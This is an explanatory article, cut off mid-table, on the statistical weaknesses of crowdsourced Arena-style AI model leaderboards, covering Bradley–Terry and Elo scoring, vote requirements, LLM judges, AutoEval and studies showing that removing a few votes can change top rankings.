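# Weaknesses of crowdsourced and arena-style comparisons of AI models

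## How pairwise votes become a ranking

Arena-style comparison ranks AI models by vote. A visitor to a website types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. The site uses a statistical procedure to turn many such votes into one score per model, then ranks the models by score. The best-known site is Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

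The method arose because the usual tests could not score much of what people ask chatbots to do. A fixed test, or benchmark, has questions with known answers, so a program can score it. It is very hard to write a program that scores a cover letter or a short story, and in the spring of 2023 new chat models were coming out every week. LMSYS, the academic group that built the site, argued in its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), for asking people to compare two answers instead. It wanted a system that could handle many models without votes on every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order. Its first table ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes from one week, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13b at the top. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the platform, added that the questions in fixed tests can leak into training data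 over time, and that for many complex tasks nobody can establish a single right answer.

The site has since grown. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes for text alone, and it keeps separate leaderboards for images, video, web development, search and other categories. Arena is now a company and, according to its *FAQ*, supports itself by offering evaluations to enterprises, developers and model labs, so its customers include the kind of firm whose products it ranks. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives Arena's valuation as $1.7 billion in January 2026.

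Other sites run their own arenas. Pax Historia's *Pax Arena Methodology*, for instance, describes blind votes on AI-written game content. A language model, called an LLM judge, can also rate answers in place of a human. GPT-4 did this for MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose results Arena once published beside its own scores.

### One battle

A battle is one comparison of two models' answers. The site supplies no prompts, so the user writes whatever prompt they like, and the two answers appear side by side. A user who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better. In the interface that Chiang and colleagues describe, the user then votes for one model or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The researchers chose comparisons over scores out of ten because a crowd of strangers has no shared scoring standard, and picking the better answer didn't seem to require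 one.

The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena's ranking counts only votes that users cast while the names are hidden, and excludes votes from a separate mode in which users choose the two models themselves. Some models have codenames because their makers have not released them yet.

When choosing which models to compare, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs of similar strength, where the result was least certain, and some pairs met far more often than others. In their data, GPT-4-Turbo faced an earlier GPT-4 in 2,564 battles, while Mistral Medium faced the small Llama 2 model in 40.

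Arena leaves many votes out of its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a July 2025 filter that thins out very common prompts and removes around 10% of votes. Another filter, which affects less than 4% of votes, removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. In September 2025, Arena also began to exclude voters with statistically unusual voting patterns. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts into battles, which it does with about one in ten such chats. Those votes favoured the answer on the left, so Arena now estimates that bias and removes it from the scores.

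### From votes to scores

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and applies to paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each AI model one number, s, and sets the chance of a win by the difference between two of them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The odds of A beating B (expected wins per loss) are e^(s_A − s_B), so the logarithm of the odds is the difference in scores. The basic formula does not include the prompt, the voter or the other models on the site.

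Leaderboards show these numbers in Elo points, a scale from chess. Multiplying s by about 174 and adding a constant gives the familiar four-digit scores, and for a lead of D points the formula becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 10-point lead means an expected win rate of only 51.4%, and a 100-point lead only 64%. In November 2026 the top text model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1,527 and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 1,520, which on this formula gives the leader a 51% chance of winning a battle between them. The model in fifteenth place was 34 points behind the leader and would still be expected to win about 45% of battles against it.

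The site can't observe the scores directly, so it infers them from the votes by maximum likelihood. It starts with trial scores, calculates how probable they make the recorded votes, and adjusts them until that probability is as high as possible. If A has won 64 of 100 matches against B, a 100-point lead for A makes that record about 53 times as probable as no lead and about 36 times as probable as a 200-point lead, so the estimated lead is near 100 points.

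With two models, the scores only restate the percentage of votes each one won. With several hundred, each model needs a single score that works across all its pairings. The basic version of the fit chooses scores so that each model's predicted number of wins, against the opponents it faced, equals its actual number. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. Arena modifies this fit by giving less weight to battles between pairs that meet often, so that those pairs do not dominate the scores.

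One consequence of the formula matters more than any other for what can go wrong with these rankings. It is the product rule, and the derivation takes two lines:

odds(A over B) × odds(B over C) = e^(s_A − s_B) × e^(s_B − s_C)

= e^(s_A − s_C) = odds(A over C)

So once the win rates for two of the three match-ups are known, the ranking model determines the third. In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4-Turbo beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 68% of the time, which is odds of about 2.1. That version beat Mixtral, an open model, 59% of the time, or odds of about 1.4. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 3.1, which predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should beat Mixtral 75% of the time, and this matches the observed rate. One example is little evidence, though, and the rule can fail for other sets of three models.

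The formula allows only wins and losses, so ties need a rule. When LMSYS adopted the model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The choice affects the size of the gaps between scores. If A wins 50 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20, counting ties as half gives A 60 wins out of 100, a lead of about 70 points. Discarding the ties gives A 50 out of 80, a lead of about 89. The converted chats that joined the data in 2026 produce no ties, because Arena discards those battles when the user skips the vote.

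### Elo, and why Arena dropped it

Arena's scores look like chess ratings because they began as chess ratings. The Elo system uses the same curve to predict a result, but it never looks at the whole record. After each game it adjusts the two players and moves on:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. If models A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32 and each wins once, the order of the wins decides which one leads. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B's win is then a mild upset, so it moves the ratings by more than 16 points, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes about 3 points ahead. A small K shrinks the effect (at K = 4 the gap is under a tenth of a point), but a strong newcomer then takes much longer to climb.

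Over thousands of battles, the order of the matches can change the ranking. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir et al., 2023) examined this problem for language models. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke et al., 2024) reports that the earlier paper found rankings could differ drastically depending on match order and on how many reshuffled orders were averaged.

Chess ratings depend on the order of games by design, because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. This reason doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights. LMSYS noticed considerable variability in its ratings soon after launch, tried to tune K, and settled on shuffling the battles into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. This steadied the scores but made the error margins too wide, because they now included the noise from the shuffling.

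LMSYS announced the switch to Bradley–Terry on 7 December 2023, in another post with the main title *Chatbot Arena*. It had every vote on file and didn't need to update ratings game by game, so it could fit all the votes at once, which gives the same result regardless of the order in which they arrived. The average ratings barely moved and the rankings stayed almost the same, but the error margins improved. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) describe the general trade-off in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. A score updated after each vote never settles, which helps if the thing it measures is changing, while a fit to all the votes converges on the true score if there is one.

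The new method assumes that a model stays the same. For that reason, LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for GPT-4 and listed its March and June 2023 versions separately, at 1,201 and 1,152 points, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the older version or whether the voters and opposing models had changed between the two periods. It also warned that companies can change a hosted model without notice, and in that case one score covers two different versions.

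The case for Bradley–Terry is less settled than its wide use suggests. Daynauth and colleagues ran four ranking methods on 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models. To measure consistency, they took triples in which most voters preferred A to B and most preferred B to C, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. Bradley–Terry kept it in 77% of triples and Elo in 68%. But when they held back a quarter of the battles and predicted the winners, Elo did better, scoring 0.90 to Bradley–Terry's 0.82, where 1 is perfect. They blame the uneven match-ups: some models had over 30,000 battles and others fewer than 1,000, and re-weighting made a negligible difference. A summary of the research, University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), favors Glicko, a relative of Elo that tracks the uncertainty in each rating, and warns that Bradley–Terry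 can make a newcomer look stronger than it is. These findings support concern about uneven sampling more than a return to Elo, because Elo's accuracy in the same experiments varied markedly with the choice of K.

### Intervals and shared ranks

A score from a finite number of votes is an estimate, and a different week's voters would have produced a slightly different one, so Arena prints a margin of error beside each score. Until July 2025 it computed these confidence intervals with a method called the bootstrap. It drew many random samples from the real votes, allowing repeats, fitted the scores again to each sample, and measured how much they varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

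The confidence intervals account for random variation in the votes, but not for the possibility that a single number per model is the wrong description. Chiang and colleagues use a type of error estimate that stays valid even if the Bradley–Terry formula is false, but only in the sense that the interval surrounds the best-fitting score, which can still misstate which model beats which.

Intervals that overlap make for doubtful ranks, and Arena has handled the doubt in two ways. The earlier rule gave a model the rank of 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so that several models could share first place. Arena's *Ranking Method* sets out the present rule. Each model gets its own "raw rank" from its score alone, and beside it stands a "rank spread", from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. Three invented models show the difference:

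| Model | Score | Interval | Earlier rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,495–1,505 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,493 | 1,487–1,499 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,486 | 1,482–1,490 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |

A and B shared first place under the earlier rule, but the rank column now shows only A in first, and readers have to check the rank spread in the next column to see that B might be ahead. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition A and C are tied, because each could be second, even though A's score interval lies entirely above C's. It is therefore safer to compare score intervals for any particular pair.

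The range of ranks a model might hold can be wide. In a replay of 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues could place GPT-4-Turbo first and the March version of GPT-4 second, but Claude 2.1 could have been anywhere from 6th to 18th. The number of votes needed to narrow such a range depends mostly on how closely matched the models are.

### What a single score commits one to

Someone who takes an Arena score at face value accepts three claims that come from the formula rather than the votes.

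One assumption is that all the models sit on a single scale, so that "better" means the same thing for every voter and every task. Haghtalab and colleagues regard this as the main conceptual flaw of the approach, since it treats every vote as if it came from one average person. They imagine six models, a to f, which 60% of users rank in alphabetical order and 40% in exactly the reverse order. The fitted ranking is alphabetical, so its top three are the models the minority likes least. The votes also break the product rule. Since a beats b by 60 to 40 and b beats c by the same margin, a should beat c about 69% of the time, but it wins only 60%.

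The scores also supply odds for pairs of models that have never met. This lets the system scale, because 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, and no site could collect a useful number of votes on each. The system infers the win rate for an untested pair through common opponents, and the prediction is as accurate as the product rule is for those models.

Finally, the order of two models should not depend on which other models are being compared, a requirement that voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the product rule holds, the true gap between A and B is the same whichever other models are on the site, and adding a model can only make the estimate of that gap more precise. If the rule fails, the fitted scores are a compromise among all the match-ups in the data, and adding or removing a model can change them.

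## How many comparisons a ranking needs

The number of votes needed to rank models by pairwise comparison is the number of pairs multiplied by the number of votes each pair needs.

With m models there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, because each model can be compared with m−1 others and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice. Going from 57 models to 300, about five times as many, therefore raises the number of pairs from 1,596 to 44,850, about 28 times as many.

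Chip Huyen's textbook *AI Engineering* lists "scalability bottlenecks" among the challenges of comparative evaluation, according to a reader's *AI Engineering Notes*. Her essay *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (Huyen, 2025) gives one reason people use comparisons despite this. A fixed test stops being useful once models get everything right, but comparisons stay informative as long as stronger models keep arriving.

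### Votes for one pair

Suppose A really is better than B, and a researcher wants enough votes to show it. The usual convention sets two limits on error. If the models are in fact equal, the chance of declaring a difference should be 5% (the significance level). If the lead is real, the chance of detecting it should be 80% (the power). The number of decisive votes, meaning votes that name a winner, is then:

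n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

Here p is A's expected win rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for 5% and 80%. A 100-point lead gives p = 0.64. The top of the fraction is then 1.38 and the bottom 0.14, so n is about 100. A 10-point lead gives p = 0.514, which shrinks the bottom to 0.014 and raises n to about 9,500. The number of votes is roughly 950,000 divided by the square of the lead in points.

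Ties increase the number of votes a ranking needs. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed Arena's public log of votes up to August 2024 and found that 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties, rising to 44% between two versions of the same model. The last column below allows for a 35% tie rate.

| Lead (points) | Expected win rate | Decisive votes | Battles, with 35% ties |
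|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 150 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 590 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 14,600 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 37,900 | 58,300 |

The 7 points between the top two text models in November 2026 would take about 19,300 decisive votes to confirm head to head.

These figures are for a single pair that the researcher chose in advance. A leaderboard lets readers compare every pair. With 57 identical models there are 1,596 pairs, so a 5% error rate would produce about 80 false differences. Keeping the chance of even one false difference down to 5% takes roughly three times as many votes per pair. LMSYS acknowledged in its 2024 paper that a rank strictly requires wider intervals than a single score does, because a rank depends on all the scores at once.

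### How thin the record is

At 9,500 votes a pair, comparing every pair of 57 models would take 15 million votes, and comparing every pair of 300 models would take 426 million. Arena had collected 9.2 million text votes in total by November 2026. Spread evenly over its 90,951 possible pairs, that would be 102 votes each, just about enough to detect a 100-point gap if none were ties.

Real votes are not spread evenly across pairs of models. The log that Bakshi and colleagues used holds 1,799,991 votes on 129 models, which make 8,256 possible pairs. An even spread would give each pair about 218 votes, but only 2,650 pairs (32%) have at least 50 decisive votes. Even 50 decisive votes can reliably show only a gap of about 140 points or more. The spread is uneven partly because two models can be compared only while both are on the site.

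In the first-year records that LMSYS published, Google's Gemini Pro faced one of the small Llama 2 models in only 30 battles and won 63% of them. Its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78%, so the record doesn't establish which model is better.

### Why a new model costs more here

Adding a model to a fixed test takes less work, because nobody has to test the older models again. The test can often be shortened as well. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a project that cut MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because models tend to differ on only a small share of the questions. It works much less well for tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

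An Arena score has meaning only relative to other scores, so a new model has to be compared with models that already have one. The next model added to the text leaderboard would create 427 new pairs, one with each model already listed. Every battle requires two new answers, one of them from a model whose strength may already be well known, and a visitor willing to read both.

The number of comparisons is limited mainly by how many visitors vote. In early 2024, LMSYS was collecting between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day across the whole site. At 1,500 a day, the 14,600 battles needed for one 10-point gap would have used up every vote for nearly ten days. Traffic has grown a great deal since. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, put the total at over 3.5 million votes in September 2025, and the text leaderboard alone had more than twice that many 14 months later. But the votes also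 have to cover more models. In simulations by LMSYS, adding models without adding votes widened the margin of error on each score.

New models have therefore received scores based on far fewer votes than the table suggests. Arena says it used to list models that it had tested before release once they had 2,000 votes. Even if all 2,000 votes were decisive, the battles were evenly matched, and the opponents' scores were known exactly, the margin of error would be about 15 points in either direction. That 30-point range is almost as wide as the 34-point gap between the first and fifteenth text models in November 2026.

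### Using votes on other pairs

Arena needs far fewer votes than this because it infers win rates through shared opponents. An estimate of A against B that goes through C is less precise than a direct one, because it carries the random error of both A against C and C against B. If every pair has the same number of votes and the models are close in strength, a comparison through one shared opponent provides half as much evidence as the direct comparison. With 57 models, each pair has 55 shared opponents, so the indirect evidence is 27.5 times the direct evidence, and the two together are 28.5 times. Each pair then needs only 333 votes of its own to match the precision of 9,500 direct ones, and the whole ranking needs about 532,000 votes instead of 15 million.

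In general, the total falls from n × m(m−1)/2 votes to n × (m−1), where m is the number of models and n is the number of votes one pair would need by itself. The total now grows in line with the number of models instead of its square, so ranking 300 models takes 2.8 million votes instead of 426 million.

All of this assumes the product rule holds. Where it fails, indirect evidence adds an error that more votes won't remove. Bakshi and colleagues found that the rule fails for closely related models, but that for unrelated models, direct and indirect results agreed closely on average.

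### Choosing the most informative pairs

A site can also save votes by choosing its battles well. LMSYS already favoured closely matched pairs, and its 2024 paper gives a more exact rule, called active sampling. The chance of showing a pair, a, is proportional to the amount by which one more vote would shrink that pair's margin of error:

P(a) ∝ √(V_a / n_a) − √(V_a / (n_a + 1))

Here n_a is the number of votes the pair already has and V_a is the estimated variance of its results, which measures how unpredictable they are. The first square root is the current standard error, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. If two pairs are equally unpredictable and one has 100 votes and the other 1,000, the rule picks the first about 31 times as often.

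LMSYS tested the active sampling rule in a simulation based on real votes. Estimating win rates to a precision of 20 percentage points took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with active sampling, so random pairing needed 54% more. For scores, the advantage nearly disappeared. A precision of 0.3 on the raw scale, about 52 Elo points, took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with active sampling, a difference of 5%. The 5% figure is more relevant because a leaderboard ranks models by score. The difference is probably so small because models can be compared through shared opponents, which makes almost any battle useful and leaves less to gain from picking the right one.

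The rule depends on the votes so far showing fairly well which pairs are still uncertain. The simulation also drew its votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, so the product rule held exactly, which a live site can't assume.

### Looking only for the best model

A company that wants to buy one model doesn't need a full ranking, only the best model. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, propose a method for this narrower problem that also accounts for price, since an answer from a large model can cost far more than one from a small model. The method assumes that there is a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other head to head. Showing that a model loses to at least one other is then enough to rule it out.

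Their three-model example shows how this saves money. A beats B 63% of the time and C 65% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. An answer from A costs 4 units, and an answer from B or C costs 1. A battle between A and C gives about 2.3 times as much evidence against C as a battle between B and C, because the result is more lopsided, but it costs 2.5 times as much (5 units instead of 2). The cheapest plan therefore has no battles between A and C, with 37% of battles between A and B and 63% between B and C.

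In tests on four sets of Arena data, a method that took price into account cost 2.4% to 5.9% less on average than the same method when it ignored price, but the error ranges of the two versions overlapped in all four sets. Concentrating on the best model saved much more. A simpler method that spends equally on all pairs cost 3.4 times as much on the text data and 4.7 times as much on the image-understanding data. On the text data, a less cautious stopping rule cut the cost by another 40%.

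Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in all seven datasets they checked, but these were small (the main text set had five models). It would be harder to be sure of one with hundreds of models and a close race at the top. The study's cost figures also include only the price of generating answers, not voters' time. Choosing pairs cleverly doesn't reduce the number of votes needed to separate two close models. If the leader is the only model that beats the runner-up, the two must be compared directly, and a 7-point gap between them takes as many votes as before.

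### Replacing the voters

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge saves the most. The judge can compare two answers in seconds, and Huyen considers such judges much cheaper than human raters, though they can still become a large expense. In one experiment she cites, adding worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost.

An LLM judge can replace voters only if it chooses as they would. According to the same essay, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time on MT-Bench, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with humans less often on real Arena battles. When LMSYS had it judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a small Llama 2 model and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5, it matched the users' votes 75.6% of the time in both sets.

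Many of these disagreements cancelled out. Users favored GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of its battles against Llama and the judge in 78.8%. Against GPT-3.5, users favored it in 76.3% and the judge in 79.4%. These gaps still equal 26 and 31 rating points, in opposite directions. They could be due to chance, because there were so few battles, but errors of that size would change the order at the top of the current leaderboard.

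*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer, automatic system ranked 66 models with a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements, at much lower cost.

Arena introduced its own substitute, AutoEval, on 30 July 2026 to score new models on the day of release, before enough people have voted. Arena first used millions of past votes to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. According to Arena, the reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose LLM judges such as GPT-5.

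For each new model, AutoEval takes prompts from live battles and one of the recorded answers to each. The new model replaces the other contestant and answers the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one side and 0.3 for the other. Arena then combines these votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the score in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour.

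To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The automatic and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98, and most of the automatic scores fell well within the margins of error of the human scores. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15.

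This is good evidence that AutoEval can separate strong models from weak ones, although it is the company's test of its own product. It is much weaker evidence that AutoEval can put the top models in the right order. A ranking of 40 models could have its top eight in reverse order and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking. Arena gives no accuracy figure for gaps under 10 points, and it notes that human votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either. Arena suggests using AutoEval to draw up a shortlist before a full round of human voting, and the results support that use.

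AutoEval assumes that future voters will judge future models much as past voters judged past ones. Arena says this may not hold, because users' expectations change and the differences between models become subtler as models improve. Arena therefore has to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes.

### What each saving gives up

When a ranking infers results through shared opponents, it gives only an estimate for most pairs of models, and there are often too few battles between the two to check it. Active sampling makes checking harder because it moves votes away from lopsided pairs, which are useful for testing the product rule. If A beats B easily and B beats C easily, the rule predicts a very lopsided result for A against C, and testing that prediction takes many battles between A and C.

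A search for the best model doesn't rank the others. It stops collecting votes on a model once there is enough evidence that another is better, so it leaves unclear whether the dropped model is second or twentieth. This may not matter to a buyer, but a public leaderboard needs the full ranking.

More votes from LLM judges do not necessarily make a score more accurate, because they reduce random error but not consistent bias. If a judge picks one of two evenly matched models 51% of the time instead of 50%, it creates a false gap of 7 points, as large as the gap between first and second place in November 2026. A million such votes would give the wrong score a very narrow margin of error. Some judges also have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single ranking can represent.

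AutoEval's reward model predicts votes from how people reacted to older answers, so it can mispredict their reaction to a model that writes in a way they haven't seen. Arena reduces this problem by labelling the automatic scores and updating them as human votes arrive. For a model that stays on the leaderboard, AutoEval therefore mostly saves waiting time, and confirming a 10-point gap still takes thousands of human votes.

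## How few votes can change the top places

A ranking can be unstable in several ways, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. The most familiar source of instability is chance, which confidence intervals measure. A harsher test is to delete the few votes that do most to keep the leader in front and see whether another model takes over. Careless voting is different from this kind of deletion because people who vote without reading spread their votes across the whole record, and nobody picks those votes for their effect on the ranking.

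Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voters in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. Both studies used the same public file of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, a small part of Arena's record, which had passed two million votes by October 2024.

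### Finding the votes that matter most

To run the deletion test, Huang and colleagues adapted a shortcut that statisticians had developed for other kinds of data analysis. Testing every possible handful of votes would mean recomputing the ranking too many times, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two of the 57,477 votes.

They begin by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Then they estimate how much the gap between two chosen models would change if each vote were missing. For one model, with the other scores held still, the estimate comes to:

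change in s ≈ (expected result − actual result) / I

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the model's predicted chance of winning, P. I is the sum of P(1 − P) over all the model's battles, so it grows with each battle, and each vote then matters less. The top of the fraction is the difference between the actual and expected results, as in the Elo formula, but with its sign reversed because the vote is being removed. The full calculation also accounts for how each removal affects every other model's score.

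Next, the researchers sort the votes by estimated effect, take those that would shrink the gap most, and add up their effects. If the total is large enough to reverse the order, they delete those votes and refit the model to the rest. Refitting gives the exact result of the deletion, so any reversal they report is real.

To test a top five instead of a single leader, the method compares each model in the top five with each model outside it, starting with the closest pairs, and stops when it finds the first pair that swaps places. Checking about 50,000 votes takes under three minutes on a laptop.

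The shortcut may overlook votes that matter together when none of them stands out alone. Its counts are therefore upper limits on how many votes are needed to change the top places. If it finds that two votes are enough, that result holds, but a small set may exist even when it finds none.

### The results

Researchers found that deleting two votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. They ran the same test on other arenas, on votes by LLM judges and on sports results.

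| Data | Who or what decided | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final scores | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Site visitors | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | Site visitors | 61 | 24,069 | 0.253% |
| MT-Bench | Expert raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

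*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, The Decoder's news report on the study, gives the Search Arena total as 24,469. The study's description of the data gives 24,069, which, unlike The Decoder's figure, matches the published share of 0.253%.

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were just as easy to change. A single vote, a win for Gemini Pro over Mixtral, kept Gemini Pro in the top ten and Mixtral out of it. Removing one vote also changed the top twenty, and removing three changed the top five. Changing the top three took 29 removals, so the number needed doesn't rise or fall steadily down the table. It depends mostly on how close the models on either side of the cut-off are.

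The treatment of ties mattered even more than the two votes. In a September 2025 version of the study, Huang and colleagues discarded ties, which left 39,716 votes. GPT-4-0125-preview then came first, and it took nine removals to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead. When they kept the ties and counted each as half a win and half a loss, GPT-4-1106-preview led without any removals. Both ways of handling ties are common, and neither involves picking out particular votes to delete.

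### Two upsets

The two deleted votes were both losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, the runner-up in the version with ties. (Parts of the paper, and the report in The Decoder, have the two GPT-4 models swapping places in the other direction, but deleting a model's losses can only raise its score.)

In one battle, the user asked how to make Python classes that others could install with pip, a standard installation tool. GPT-4-0125-preview gave complete steps with code. The user preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, a shorter outline that broke off mid-word. The paper ranks Vicuna-13b 43rd in one place and 22nd in another. In the other battle, a computer science student wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested ten, including a compiler and a memory allocator. The student preferred the answer from the 45th-ranked model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which listed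 chatbots, shopping recommendations and other ideas with little connection to C++.

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 how easily a user could tell the answers apart, on a scale where 5 meant that one was clearly better. It gave 4.5 for the first pair and 5 for the second, and favoured GPT-4-0125-preview both times. This suggests that the votes were unusual, although GPT-4-0125-preview's answer came first in both prompts to the judge. The votes may still have been sincere. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as saying that a user might have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention, but that nobody can know.

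The formula shows why upsets like these have such a large effect. Suppose model A leads model B by one point. A has been in 4,000 battles and B in 1,000, nearly all against evenly matched opponents. Then I is about 250 for B.

| Vote removed | Expected result for B | Change in the gap, in B's favor |
|---|---|---|
| B's loss to a model 300 points weaker | 0.85 | 0.59 points |
| B's loss to A | 0.50 | 0.43 points |
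| B's loss to another equal model | 0.50 | 0.35 points |

Removing two of B's losses to the weak model closes the one-point gap, but removing two of its losses to A does not. If A had been in as few battles as B, removing a head-to-head loss would have had more effect than removing an upset, because it would also have lowered A's score noticeably. In the real data, GPT-4-1106-preview had been in more battles than any other model, so single votes barely changed its score, and the quickest way to change the order was to raise its rival's score.

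The Bradley–Terry model does not use the content of the prompts, so other losses to equally weak opponents would have had the same effect on the ranking. These two users therefore did not decide the ranking, just as no particular voter decides an election won by one vote, because every vote for the winner was equally decisive.

### Worst case and ordinary case

The most obvious objection to this study is that deleting only a model's losses is not the same as correcting real errors. A strong model should sometimes lose to a weak one. If it should win 85% of such battles, an accurate record includes 15 losses in every 100, and deleting those makes the model look better than it is. Honest mistakes would also sometimes favour GPT-4-0125-preview, which would partly cancel out the mistakes against it.

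Huang and colleagues deleted votes at random to see whether the leader would change. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it kept first place 97% of the time. In the other eight datasets, the leader kept first place in every trial with 1% removed. These included the basketball data, where removing 17 well-chosen games was enough to change the leader.

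Removing 1% of the votes at random typically moves the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, so a change of leader in 23% of these trials implies a lead of roughly 0.07 standard errors. The 0.1% trials imply about 0.06. A lead would have to be at least 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On these figures, the order of the two GPT-4 models was close to random, and a new set of votes of the same size could easily have reversed it.

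That supports another reply, that the models were too close for their order to matter. Huang and colleagues' own results also support it. When they deleted every battle involving GPT-4-1106-preview, it took 38 removals to unseat the remaining leader. When they also deleted the battles of the other models down to fifth place, it took 63. Across their datasets, small gaps in score went with small numbers of removals.

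Basketball games are decided by points, so careless voting can't explain why 17 of 109,892 games change the top team. A close race under a Bradley–Terry ranking is enough to produce the effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best teams in the league's history are too close in ability for their order to mean much.

The percentages also make large datasets look worse than they are. Suppose two models have met N times and the leader has won just often enough to pass the 5% significance test. It has about 1.96 × √N more wins than losses, and removing that many wins levels the record. That is 62 removals with 1,000 votes (6.2%), 620 with 100,000 (0.62%), and about 6,200 with 10 million (0.06%). The evidence that the leader is better is equally strong in all three cases. Conference slides for Huang, Shen and colleagues' *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*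 cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. By that rule, a lead that just passes the 5% test is questionable whenever there are more than about 38,000 votes.

The percentage is more informative about errors that all run in the same direction, because extra votes don't reduce them. If 2% of the votes between the top two text models of November 2026 were spurious wins for the leader, removing them would erase its 7-point lead, whether the total was a thousand votes or a million.

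One could still reply that Arena's confidence intervals already handle the problem. A lead of 0.07 standard errors is well within any reasonable interval, and under Arena's earlier rule the two GPT-4 models would have shared first place. Anyone who had read the intervals would have learned little from the effect of deleting two votes.

This is a good answer for careful readers, but companies advertise first place, and Arena's rank column now lists only one model there.

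Unlike the deletion test, confidence intervals also assume that the votes are independent draws from the population of interest. On Arena, the same person can vote many times. If one visitor with unusual taste casts 50 votes, an ordinary interval counts them as 50 separate pieces of evidence and comes out too narrow. The deletion test can identify the votes an investigator should look at first, but it can't show that one person cast them.

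### Careless voters

Deletion removes a few votes chosen for maximum effect, whereas Zhao and colleagues altered a larger number that were not chosen this way. They treated the public file as the true record, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of its votes with random ones, and recalculated the ranking. They tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
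|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

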